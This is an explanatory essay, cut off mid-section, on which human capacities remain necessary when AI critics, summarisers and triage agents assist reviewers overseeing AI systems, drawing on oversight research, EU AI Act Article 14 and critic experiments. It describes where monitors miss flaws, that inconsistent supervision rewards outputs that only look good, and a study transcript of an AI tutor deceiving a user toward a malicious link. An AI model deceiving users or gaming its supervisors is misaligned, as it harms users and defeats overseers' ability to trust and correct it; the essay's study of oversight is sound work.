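# Human oversight of AI systems with AI assistance: which human capacities remain necessary

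## What is AI-assisted oversight, and what makes a human capacity necessary in it?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of an AI system as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. Technology may support them, and in AI-assisted oversight that technology is another AI system, which might look up evidence, write criticisms or suggest a verdict.

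An *overseer* is a person responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong and acting on it. A *reviewer* is an overseer who judges particular outputs or actions (experimenters usually say *rater*). The *assistant* is the AI that helps the reviewer judge the *reviewed system*, and the same model may fill both roles. A *capacity* is something a person can do with their own mind, such as recalling a fact, holding attention, checking an argument or weighing one value against another.

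Reviewers need help because there is too much work for them to check and some of it is too difficult. Research on this problem is called *scalable oversight*, or amplified oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents its two best-known definitions, the first concerned with volume and the second with difficulty. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. A reviewer with two hundred ordinary code changes to read in a morning faces the first problem, while a reviewer who cannot follow a single proof faces the second. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, list AI critics and debates between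 models among the proposed remedies. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, explains the shared hope that people's ability to supervise will grow along with the models' abilities.

Human judgements enter at several points in the life of an AI system. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, identifies them in the choice of training data, the preferences that models learn from, audits, and the supervision of agents at work. The paper lists limited attention among five bottlenecks in human supervision. The effect of a mistake depends on where it happens. One careless approval in deployment lets one bad action through, whereas a model trained on human ratings can learn the raters' habitual errors and repeat them. This is the first concern listed in *Cognitive Science*, a page in the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute.

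### The steps of a review

Suppose refunds at an online shop sometimes fail because the bank's server answers too slowly. A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself, to make the program retry these refunds. The agent changes six files and submits a pull request, which is a proposal that needs approval before it joins the shop's code. An AI critic has already commented on it. The change has a flaw that makes the program issue a refund again if the bank already paid it but answered late.

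Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise coding agents and identified seven stages, including waiting for the agent and fixing its code by hand. A single review can be divided more simply. The reviewer sets the standard, chooses what to look at, gathers evidence, judges, and then decides or intervenes. In practice, reviewers return to earlier steps because the evidence often shows that the standard was incomplete.

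Setting the standard means deciding what would make the change acceptable. In the shop, the standard includes an unwritten rule that no customer gets the same refund twice. An assistant can help identify such unstated requirements. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a model drafts a requirements document for a user who cannot fully specify what they want, and an expert then judges how well the document matches the user's intent. A code critic also applies a standard that somebody supplied. The instructions for one in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* direct it to issues such as correctness, performance, security and maintainability. Under those instructions, a double refund counts as incorrect only if the request or the code makes clear that the shop forbids it.

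The next step is choosing what to look at. Here the assistant is a triage tool, which sorts cases so that few reach a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at OpenAI. The coding agent may act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and a separate agent approves or denies any action that would reach outside it. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approves 713 of the other 720 and denies 7. After four of the denials the coding agent finds a safer route, and in the other three cases it stops and waits for the user. The user therefore never has to approve the other 9,997 actions, including any that the reviewing agent should have stopped. In a test on synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the reviewing agent denied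 90.3% and let the rest through.

A summariser does something similar within a single change. It condenses six files into a paragraph, and the developer opens the files that the paragraph makes sound risky. "Adds retries to refund requests" would be an accurate summary of the shop's change but give her no reason to worry.

A reviewer can gather evidence with an evidence finder, such as the one Bridgers's team at Google DeepMind built for fact-checking, which runs searches and writes a report for the rater. In code review, an evidence finder would run tests and read the files around the change. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's success verifiable when evidence outside the model's own account can confirm it. Code is comparatively easy to verify in this sense because it has tests and a line-by-line record of what changed. The shop's developer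 could pull up the bank's documentation in seconds and learn whether the bank ignores a repeated request, but she would first have to think of the question, unless the critic had raised it.

Judging sets the evidence against the standard. The usual assistant at this step is the critic, which reads the work and points out flaws. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain how OpenAI designed the one in Codex, its coding product, where the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. They wanted findings that maximise

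$$pS - V - (1 - p)F$$

where $p$ is the probability that a finding is right, $S$ is what catching the flaw would save, $V$ is the cost of checking the finding, and $F$ is the damage that a false alarm does. Some invented numbers show what follows for the refund. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the double payment is real, that checking takes an hour, and that a false alarm does two hours' worth of damage. If catching the flaw would save ten hours, the sum is 2 − 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and a critic that met this aim would leave the flaw out. If catching it would save a hundred hours, the sum is 17.4, and the comment appears. Whether the developer hears of the problem thus depends on how serious the critic's estimate makes it, which leads back to the standard. It also means that a review with no comments is weak evidence that the change is sound. OpenAI accepted that some real bugs would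 go unmentioned, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms.

The comments that do appear also need sorting. On changes that Codex had written entirely by itself, 46% of the critic's comments led to an edit, and the rest were dismissed or overlooked. Critics also don't cover everything that human reviewers discuss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. Over 95% of the AI agents' comments concerned defects or improvements to the code, while human reviewers also tried to understand the change, discussed its testing and passed on knowledge to colleagues.

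Other assistants change what the person has to judge. Shi and colleagues adapted a task splitter, in which the model states the overall objective, divides the task into subtasks and answers each one several times. If its answers to a subtask agree, it suggests an answer that the person can edit. It leaves the uncertain subtasks to the person. In the refund example, the person might only have to decide whether the bank ignores repeated requests, which is much easier than deciding whether to approve six files. Shi and colleagues also adapted an assistant that offers up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason, and lets the rater choose.

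Last, somebody approves the change, rejects it, asks for another attempt or stops the agent. Companies differ on how much of this they hand over to AI. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a team of critics that runs on nearly every pull request in the company. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, but the tool cannot approve anything, which is "still a human call". OpenAI's triage agent does approve actions, but only those at the edge of the sandbox. Open-source practice is looser than either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories. Agents alone reviewed 7,625 of them, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both took part in 4,034. The rest show no review, although maintainers may have read some of them without commenting.

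### A test for redundancy

An assistant of some kind now exists for every step, so the question is which of the developer's own abilities still matter. The answer depends on what "necessary" and "redundant" mean. The definitions that follow are working definitions, not established ones.

A human capacity is necessary, given a particular AI tool, if a reviewer who lacks it oversees worse than an otherwise identical reviewer who has it, and redundant if she oversees just as well. This comparison assumes that both reviewers use the same tool on the same cases, drawn from the whole range of the work, including cases where the tool errs.

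The condition about errors matters most. Suppose a critic gives the right verdict on 95 changes out of 100, and two reviewers both follow it on those 95. On the other five, one reviewer catches three mistakes and her colleague catches none. They finish with 98 and 95 correct verdicts, a gap that is easy to dismiss, and a trial that included only the 95 would find no gap at all. Bridgers describes a related trap in experiments on assistance, where average accuracy can rise even though raters do worse than they would alone whenever the assistant is wrong. The count must also include cases where a skilled reviewer overrules a tool that was right. If she reverses three correct verdicts and fixes three wrong ones, her skill hasn't improved the total. Some errors also matter more than others, as a double refund does compared with a misspelt comment.

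Suppose two people need the price of one credit hour when twelve cost $6,766. One can do long division on paper and the other has forgotten how. With a calculator, both get $563.83, so forgetting long division makes no difference. But they still need to know that the problem calls for division, because the calculator performs whichever operation they enter. That knowledge can't be taken for granted. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) found that roughly 15% of the university students they studied did not know offhand how to work out 15% of 21.

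People who use a tool also have to notice when its result is absurd. LaCour and colleagues programmed an on-screen calculator to give wrong answers on certain problems. On a problem about credit hours, it displayed 648. Long division would expose the error, but so would a rough estimate, since 12 times 600 is already 7,200. Only 8 of the 109 students who used the calculator on this problem showed suspicion, by re-entering the calculation or overriding the answer. On an easier subtraction problem, 20 of 94 did. When the researchers raised the error from 15% to 120%, which in one version of the subtraction problem put a grandmother's age well over 100, 53 of 87 showed suspicion. Numeracy, meaning a person's grasp of mathematical concepts, predicted who became suspicious but not who used the calculator. This fits the test for a necessary capacity, because everyone had the same tool and the difference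 appeared when it failed. However, the evidence is correlational, and numerate students may well have differed in other ways.

Long division is redundant because calculator errors usually come from a slipped key or the wrong operation, and the result is often far enough off for an estimate to catch it. If a calculator were occasionally wrong by half a percent, no estimate would catch the error, and users would again need an exact way to check. So whether a human capacity is redundant depends on the particular tool and the errors it makes.

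### Three reasons why a capacity may be necessary

The simplest reason to call a human capacity necessary is that results get worse without it. For example, a developer who knows a shop's unwritten rule about refunds blocks a code change that breaks it, while a colleague who doesn't know the rule lets the change through. Comparing the two reviewers' decisions shows the effect directly.

A capacity may also be necessary because nobody could check the tool without it. Suppose the critic had been right about every change for a year. A reviewer who couldn't read code would have done as well that year as one who could, so code reading would appear redundant in a test on that year's cases. But the reviewer who couldn't read code would be unable to tell whether the critic remained reliable after the next update. OpenAI had a similar problem when it measured its own critic against bugs that people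 had already confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues write in their account of code review that if the critic reports something new, the evaluation cannot show whether the finding is correct "without additional human input". Somebody must be able to check the critic, though not every reviewer needs to. A few engineers who re-examine a sample of changes might be enough.

A third kind of necessity arises because some decisions lack authority unless a suitable person makes them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight as supervision by one or more people, who usually have the authority to change how the system runs or what it brings about. Open-source projects have begun to write down similar expectations. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their policies generally permit AI help but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. Authority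 is a position, not a capacity, but to exercise it a person must understand what they are approving and be able to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn against making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to prevent it, and Zhu and Cai similarly note that the presence of a takeover button does not prove effective control. Comparing results cannot detect this kind of necessity, because a program that predicted the developer's every verdict would match her score, yet the shop would still have nobody who had approved the change and could answer for it.

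## Which capacities do the main accounts say an overseer must have?

An overseer with the authority to stop a system may still let it do harm because she does not notice the problem, is too exhausted to act, or has a reason to look away. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They count an overseer as effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, which means that some action open to her would avert the risk, and the self-control to carry it out. She must also have epistemic access, which means knowing that the risk is coming and which action would help, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to help.

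### What each condition rules out

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Someone who can only watch lacks it, as does someone who has only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as pressing a broken stop button or raising objections that nobody in the workplace acts on. An option that is expensive, like halting a whole production line, still counts as real. How much power is needed varies by system. A factory robot might need a stop button, but for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the supplier.

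Overseers have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what each would lead to. A person who has a working stop button but cannot tell when to press it lacks epistemic access. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect, but it can include social and cultural norms, such as the online shop's unwritten rule against paying a refund twice, because some risks can't be recognized without knowing them.

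Self-control is the ability to choose any of the available courses of action and follow it through. A severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it, and so does a healthy one whose job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Attention therefore depends partly on how the employer designs the work. On this account, hitting a stop button by reflex counts as self-controlled because the person followed through on a decision, even if it took a split second.

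The requirement of fitting intentions excludes people who don't try, have conflicting interests or mean harm. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, but uses them to make admissions decisions worse. A more ordinary case is a hiring manager who must correct unfairness in an AI system's recommendations and also invite only the strongest candidates. The shop's developer would have a similar conflict if her bonus depended on how many code changes she approved.

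Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list because a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, and the other conditions already cover both. They also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. A developer who could not have known about the double refund is therefore not morally responsible for it, even if her name is on the approval. They warn against reading legal responsibility the same way.

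The word "sufficient" makes these conditions impossible to refute by experiment. An overseer has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so if she misses an error despite excellent information, one can still conclude that her knowledge was insufficient. The conditions are therefore more useful for classifying failures than for predicting them. Sterz and colleagues defend the vagueness as deliberate, because overseeing a factory robot and overseeing an admissions tool require different things.

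They also leave open how much of the knowledge must come from the overseer herself. Sterz and colleagues say that explanations of a system's outputs can improve epistemic access, as can tools that select which outputs a person reviews. If the developer learns from an AI critic that the bank may pay a refund and answer late, she knows this just as surely as a colleague who worked it out alone, but whether she must be *able* to work it out is a separate question.

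Gaube and colleagues come closer to answering it, because they break the overseer's knowledge into parts. They describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a person collects cues until the evidence justifies stepping in. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. In the refund case, the developer must have access to the bank's documentation, notice the lines of code that handle a slow answer, and realise that a late answer doesn't mean a failed payment. An assistant can easily make information available, and it can also point out a suspicious line. Interpretation is harder to delegate because it depends on the overseer's experience, her prior beliefs and how serious she thinks a mistake would be.

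The capacities an overseer needs also depend on how much the organisation expects of her. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. To take over, she must know the current situation. To detect errors, she must be able to judge the outputs, and synergy also requires her to leave correct outputs alone. Their framework allows people to share this work, so a radiologist might correct a single report while someone else watches for a slow decline in the system's accuracy.

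The four conditions have become fairly standard in this field. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that a working group adopted them at a week-long seminar in 2025. Four of the group's six members had co-written the original paper, so this shows influence more than independent support. A second group, on legal questions, concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight needs a normative judgement about how much remaining risk is acceptable.

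### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14 covers the systems it classes as high-risk, such as many recruitment tools, and says that people must be able to oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in March 2024 and later corrected, which Sterz and colleagues quote, the overseer must be enabled to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances:

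- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

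Sterz and colleagues match the last two items to causal power and self-control, and the items on understanding and interpretation to epistemic access. Intentions have almost no counterpart in the list because the law regulates what people do, although large fines give companies a reason to take oversight seriously. Under their conditions, an overseer may also need to understand the system's input as well as its output, which the list omits. For example, a recruitment tool could process a file correctly and still reject the applicant because the file gave the wrong qualifications.

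They find the item on automation bias puzzling because it names only one psychological tendency, when exhaustion or hindsight bias could do as much damage. Being aware of a bias is also not enough to resist it. A reviewer may know that people trust reliable tools too much and still approve the next change without reading it.

Article 14 mainly requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to make oversight possible. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them, as the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explained at a seminar reported by Langer and colleagues. The Act doesn't specify how many errors such a person should catch. European standards bodies are supposed to make the duties more concrete, but in a dispute the courts would still have to decide whether a particular arrangement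 was effective.

Lauber-Rönsberg also noted that the oversight duties don't apply to AI systems intended only for a "preparatory task", and that it is unclear how to read this exception. An AI assistant that gathers evidence for a human decision might seem to fit it, even if the reviewer hardly ever departs from the assistant's findings.

These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the July 2026 National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

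### How much must an overseer understand?

The Act requires understanding but sets no minimum. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) try to define one, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. It is the least task-relevant understanding that a person with AI assistance, in a given field and role, must retain to sustain meaningful oversight, autonomy and accountable participation in decisions. This is a position paper and reports no new data.

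Lin and colleagues argue that experts come to understand their work by building solutions, which teaches them which assumptions matter, what evidence is missing and how things fail. When an AI system delivers a finished answer, the expert no longer builds the solution and is left to decide whether the answer looks plausible. Because the answer is fluent, she may stop checking when it sounds right instead of when she has tested it. In routine cases the tool makes up for whatever she no longer understands, so the loss goes unnoticed. Lin and colleagues expect oversight to collapse when something unusual happens and she has to say which assumption failed, even though she is still formally in charge.

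Lin and colleagues say an overseer needs three abilities to stay above the threshold, and that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Verification capacity is the ability to try to prove an output wrong by finding unsupported steps or contradictions that fluent wording can hide. Reconstruction capacity is the ability to rebuild the reasoning behind a result, including its assumptions and trade-offs, under time pressure and without an automated summary. Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that a task should not go ahead because evidence is missing or the risk is too uncertain. The shop's developer would use verification capacity to try to disprove the claim that the new retries are safe, and reconstruction capacity to trace how a late answer from the bank leads to a second payment. If she then found that nobody knew how the bank treats repeated requests, boundary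 awareness would lead her to hold the change back.

Lin and colleagues ask overseers to keep only part of the skill of doing the job by hand. Software developers must be able to reason about how a program might fail and about its invariants, the conditions that must always hold (one payment per refund, for instance), but they don't need to memorise syntax. Doctors don't need to be able to diagnose patients without AI, as long as they know the basics of constructing a differential (a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms), can spot contradictions, and know when to call for help.

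This position is hard to maintain, and the paper doesn't maintain it consistently. Its abstract says the threshold does not require "full reasoning reconstruction", yet a later passage makes oversight depend on a person's ability to replicate the system's reasoning when the system is unavailable, contested or wrong. The proposed test for doctors includes setting out a differential diagnosis unaided, which is a large part of diagnosing a patient. The most charitable reading is that overseers must be able to rebuild the key structure of the reasoning but may forget the rest. The requirement then depends on what counts as key in each job, most of which Lin and colleagues leave to the institutions concerned.

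The claim that oversight fails suddenly also needs evidence. A schematic graph illustrates it, with performance rising while understanding falls below a threshold. But unusual cases differ in difficulty, so a reviewer whose understanding is declining would presumably fail on the hardest ones first and the easier ones later, and oversight would get worse gradually. It would collapse suddenly only if most of the dangerous cases required about the same level of understanding. If there is a real threshold, an employer can test for it and certify those who pass, but if the decline is gradual, choosing a pass mark means deciding how many missed errors to tolerate.

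Lin and colleagues want institutions to run such tests periodically with the AI switched off. Developers would diagnose bugs planted by an examiner, and doctors would review patient charts containing deliberate errors. When people fall short, the institution could redesign how they work with the tool, narrow their role, add a second reviewer, or give the responsibility to someone who can handle it. It should not keep holding them accountable for decisions they can no longer check.

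They also consider the objection that better AI will make human understanding unnecessary. They reply that fewer failures give people less practice, which leaves them less prepared for the rare failure that remains. That is a good reason to worry about practice, but it answers the objection only if a person has to handle that failure.

### Capacities that already fall short

Voudouris and colleagues start from what people do badly. All five of their bottlenecks are obstacles to reliable human supervision.

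An overseer's judgement can be biased and can shift with context. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues give examples from decades of psychology in their workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*. Adding an irrelevant third option can change which of two others a person prefers. Seeing a number beforehand can skew an estimate, and people often stop searching once they find something good enough. But researchers have rarely applied this work to judgements about open-ended text, so it is uncertain how much each effect distorts the ratings that developers use to train AI models.

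Another bottleneck is that values are contested and vary between people, between cultures and over time. Limited attention and throughput is the most familiar of the five bottlenecks. UK AISI points out in its research agenda that a person auditing an AI system might see material that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure.

Limited counterfactual reasoning is difficulty working out what would happen if circumstances were different. The developer needs this ability to see the flaw in the refund code, which causes harm only when the bank pays but replies late. The remaining bottleneck, expertise-limited verification, arises when the person judging the work lacks the expertise to assess it. UK AISI gives the example of judges who cannot tell from reading a piece of code whether it will run.

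These are weaknesses in a signal that Voudouris and colleagues want to amplify so that it stays reliable as AI systems do more work and harder work. They are not a list of capacities that humans must keep. The attention bottleneck shows that oversight, as currently organised, depends on human attention, but a tool that sorted cases well might reduce that dependence. Shi and colleagues say only that oversight rests on human judgement "today", and that the person at the end of the chain is fast becoming the weak link. They add that inconsistent supervision rewards behaviour that looks good without being good.

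Sterz and colleagues treat attention as a condition of effective oversight, while Voudouris and colleagues treat it as a weakness. The two views are compatible, because oversight can depend on attention even if human attention is unreliable. An employer who followed the first view would shorten shifts and make the work less monotonous. Following the second might also mean trying to take people out of the steps that need sustained attention.

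Contested values don't fit this pattern so well. In its research problem, UK AISI assumes that an output has a true quality that is knowable in theory, even if raters can't see it. That makes sense for code, which either runs or doesn't. But where people disagree about what is good, there may be no hidden answer for an amplified signal to approach. *Human-AI Complementarity: A Goal for Amplified Oversight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats human values as an area where people are by definition more accurate than AI. It argues that people will probably have to keep giving input because their values continue to change and AI is unlikely to work out what they want in completely new situations. However, raters often judge on behalf of other people, and the definition doesn't guarantee accuracy there, since a rater can be as wrong about other people's values as a machine can.

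### Knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable

Metacognition is psychologists' term for a person's knowledge and control of their own thinking. In oversight, the important part is knowing when one's judgement is likely to be wrong. Differences in this ability can matter even when reviewers are equally accurate.

UK AISI poses as an open question whether developers could improve AI training by giving more weight to the judgements in which raters express confidence, or to the raters whose confidence best matches their accuracy. An invented example shows why the match between confidence and accuracy matters. Two reviewers each judge 100 code changes and get 80 right. Each marks the 30 verdicts she trusts least, and a specialist correctly redoes them. If the first reviewer's doubts are well placed, the marked verdicts might include 18 of her 20 mistakes, and the final count would be 98 correct.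 If the second reviewer's doubts are unrelated to her mistakes, the marked verdicts would include about 6 of her 20, and the final count would be about 86.

Reviewers also need metacognition to decide how long to spend on each case. UK AISI notes that the best policy is to decide very easy and very hard cases quickly, because extra time changes little in either, and to save reflection for those in between. It asks whether people who judge AI outputs can learn to do this. They would have to recognise early that a case was beyond them, and many conscientious people may find that harder than continuing to work on it.

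An assistant makes this harder because the reviewer must also compare her own reliability with the tool's. She will ignore good advice if she overrates herself and follow bad advice if she overrates the tool. UK AISI observes that non-experts can judge a human expert's trustworthiness from surface features such as tone and crispness, and asks whether similar signals exist for AI. The warning about fluency from Lin and colleagues is a reason to doubt that they do, since an AI system can be equally fluent whether it is right or wrong.

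The other accounts mention metacognition but don't treat it as a separate capacity. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of one way their judgement can fail. Sterz and colleagues suggest training people to recognise when they are becoming inattentive. *Cognitive Readiness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a narrative review by Tremblay, de Hemptinne and colleagues, discusses the subject at greater length. It examines the cognitive, metacognitive and team skills that may help people work with AI. The challenges it lists include calibrating trust, keeping track of the situation and working with systems that may surpass their human colleagues. A narrative review is suited to identifying skills that might matter, but not to measuring how much each contributes.

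Sterz and colleagues also consider what makes someone a good overseer. They propose that training can help with all four of their conditions. They expect domain expertise to improve knowledge and sometimes causal power, and conscientiousness to support knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. They expect exhaustion and automation bias to weaken those same three. Most of this is based on reasoning, and they say that parts of the scheme need considerable empirical research. The best-supported suggestion is training with deliberate errors. They cite Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) as evidence that people who encounter a system's errors in training can become better at identifying them later. They acknowledge that the benefits of training seem inconsistent across studies.

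The calculator experiment by LaCour, Cantú and Davis linked one trait, numeracy, to noticing errors. Numeracy is knowledge of the subject matter rather than a general talent for working with machines. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an employer choosing someone to oversee a coding agent should test whether candidates understand code before asking how conscientious they are. However, a single correlational result about calculators is weak evidence for that conclusion.

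### Where the accounts disagree

All these accounts call for the overseer to understand something about the case. They differ on whether she must be able to do so without a tool's help. Article 14 expressly allows for interpretation tools, and Sterz and colleagues count such aids as ways to gain knowledge. Voudouris and colleagues want to strengthen human judgement where it is weak. Only Lin and colleagues require the overseer to show that she can reason with the tool switched off.

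Lin and colleagues test people without the tool, so their test does not measure redundancy as defined earlier, which compares two reviewers who both have the tool. A developer might fail an unaided exam and still catch every mistake the critic makes, or pass it and then approve a bad change because the critic approved it. Lin and colleagues accept the second possibility, saying that a person can defer to the AI in the moment and still be above the threshold. An unaided exam is good evidence that a capacity is necessary only if people who do well on it also catch more errors when they have the tool.

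The exam is also justified where the tool may become unavailable and the work cannot wait. The shop can postpone its code change if the critic is offline for an afternoon, but an air traffic controller whose system fails must be able to keep aircraft apart without it until it returns.

The table below lists the capacities these accounts discuss. It omits causal power, which comes from a person's position and equipment, and fitting intentions, which are not abilities. The reasons it lists are the three introduced earlier, shortened to "results", "checking the tool" and "authority". Hardly any of the support comes from measurements.

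| Capacity | Who calls it necessary | Reason | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong and how to intervene | Sterz and colleagues; Gaube and colleagues; Article 14 | Results; authority, because moral responsibility requires knowledge | Argument; legal requirement |
| Holding attention and following through on a decision | Sterz and colleagues. Voudouris and colleagues call limited attention a bottleneck | Results; authority | Argument |
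| Trying to prove an output wrong | Lin and colleagues | Results; checking the tool | Argument, plus one correlation: numerate students more often suspected a faulty calculator |
| Rebuilding the reasoning without help | Lin and colleagues | Results when the tool fails; checking the tool; authority | Argument |
| Recognising when to stop or call for help | Lin and colleagues | Results | Argument |
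| Working out what would happen in other circumstances | Nobody directly. Voudouris and colleagues call its limits a bottleneck | Results | Argument |
| Judging what people value | *Human-AI Complementarity* | Results, because people are by definition more accurate here | Argument |
| Knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable | Article 14, for automation bias only. UK AISI asks whether developers can make use of it | Results | Legal requirement; open question |

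## Does an AI assistant make reviewers more accurate?

Hardly anyone has measured which capacities an overseer needs, but researchers have studied the narrower question of whether people judge AI outputs more accurately with help from another AI system. The earliest results, from studies of AI critics, were encouraging.

### Early experiments with critics

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models at OpenAI to criticise summaries of stories and articles. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game, and the critique identified the error. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than people without them. Writers had planted a flaw in some summaries to mislead readers, and people with critiques found those flaws 50% more often.

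This kind of help is meant to work because checking a flaw is easier than finding one, as with the double refund. Most of the flaws that people reported with help came from the model. They took about as many flaws from the model as unaided people found in total, which implies that they added only about half that number themselves.

Critique models also raise false problems. Saunders and colleagues made their model write a critique of every summary, even a perfect one, so a person reading a good summary had to recognise that the criticism was empty. They also found no clear sign that larger models close the gap between detecting a flaw in an answer and explaining it, so a model may detect a problem but leave it out of its critique.

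In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied code instead of summaries. They paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, and to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4, caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code and could run it. After reading their reviews, McAleese and colleagues attributed the gap mainly to the brevity of the reviews, then to reviewers not knowing particular Python libraries, and last to bugs that were hard to spot.

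CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead reviewers to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. When contractors edited its comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer false ones than it did. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. Their work had shifted from finding bugs to rejecting false alarms, which still requires the ability to read code.

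Whether the team beat the critic depends on the measure. Shi and colleagues cite this experiment as one where adding people did not improve on the model alone, which is fair if the aim is to catch bugs. McAleese and colleagues count it as a success because the team was as thorough as the critic and raised fewer false alarms. Most of the code in the study had bugs, but a reviewer at work must also recognise code that is fine, so the number of flaws she finds is a poor measure of how often she reaches the right verdict.

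### Help on the questions a model found hardest

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) sought *complementarity*, where a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone. They measured the verdicts that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 420 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific gave on 1,886 questions. The questions covered facts, comprehension of a long story, logic puzzles, graduate-level science, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

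On the 952 questions in the main comparison, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of people without its help was right 49.9% of the time. These people could search the web and consult other AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI exclusively.

Xu and colleagues then offered help on the questions where the model had the least confidence, because a second opinion should be most useful there. The final comparison included 122 of these questions, and the model got 76 wrong.

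With *top-2 assistance*, each person saw the model's two likeliest answers and a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model had got wrong, accuracy rose only from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be chance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

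Xu and colleagues conclude that people improved by accepting good suggestions rather than by overruling bad ones. That is plausible, but the margins of error for the two gains overlap, so the difference between them is uncertain. People also caught at least as many of the model's errors with help as without it.

Whether suggested answers helped depended on the question. For a question about a long story, a suggestion gave people something specific to look for and could be confirmed quickly. Suggestions did harm on tedious tasks, such as evaluating a deeply nested logical expression. A patient person can work through one of these, but is tempted not to when given an answer. Using AI critics assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which isn't true here because the only way to check the answer is to redo the whole task.

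In the other kind of help, *subtask delegation*, the model divided each question into about nine smaller ones and proposed an answer to each. A person had to answer those where the model's confidence was below 0.8, and could change the rest. The model then combined these answers into a final one. The majority result for each question was right on 36 of the 122, compared with 43 for people without help. Delegation did better than people without help on long stories (10 of 16, compared with 6) and much worse on graduate-level science (1 of 12, compared with 6).

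The test included 17 transcripts that might show an AI assistant deceiving someone, and delegation produced the wrong combined answer on all of them. People without help had judged 9 correctly, and the model alone 14. The paper's main text describes this as no gain, which understates the drop in accuracy. In one transcript, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model split the case into ten questions about matters such as weeds and keeping cats away, none of them about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Without these 17 transcripts, delegation would have made almost no difference, with 36 correct answers out of 105 instead of 34.

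### How often people could correct a model

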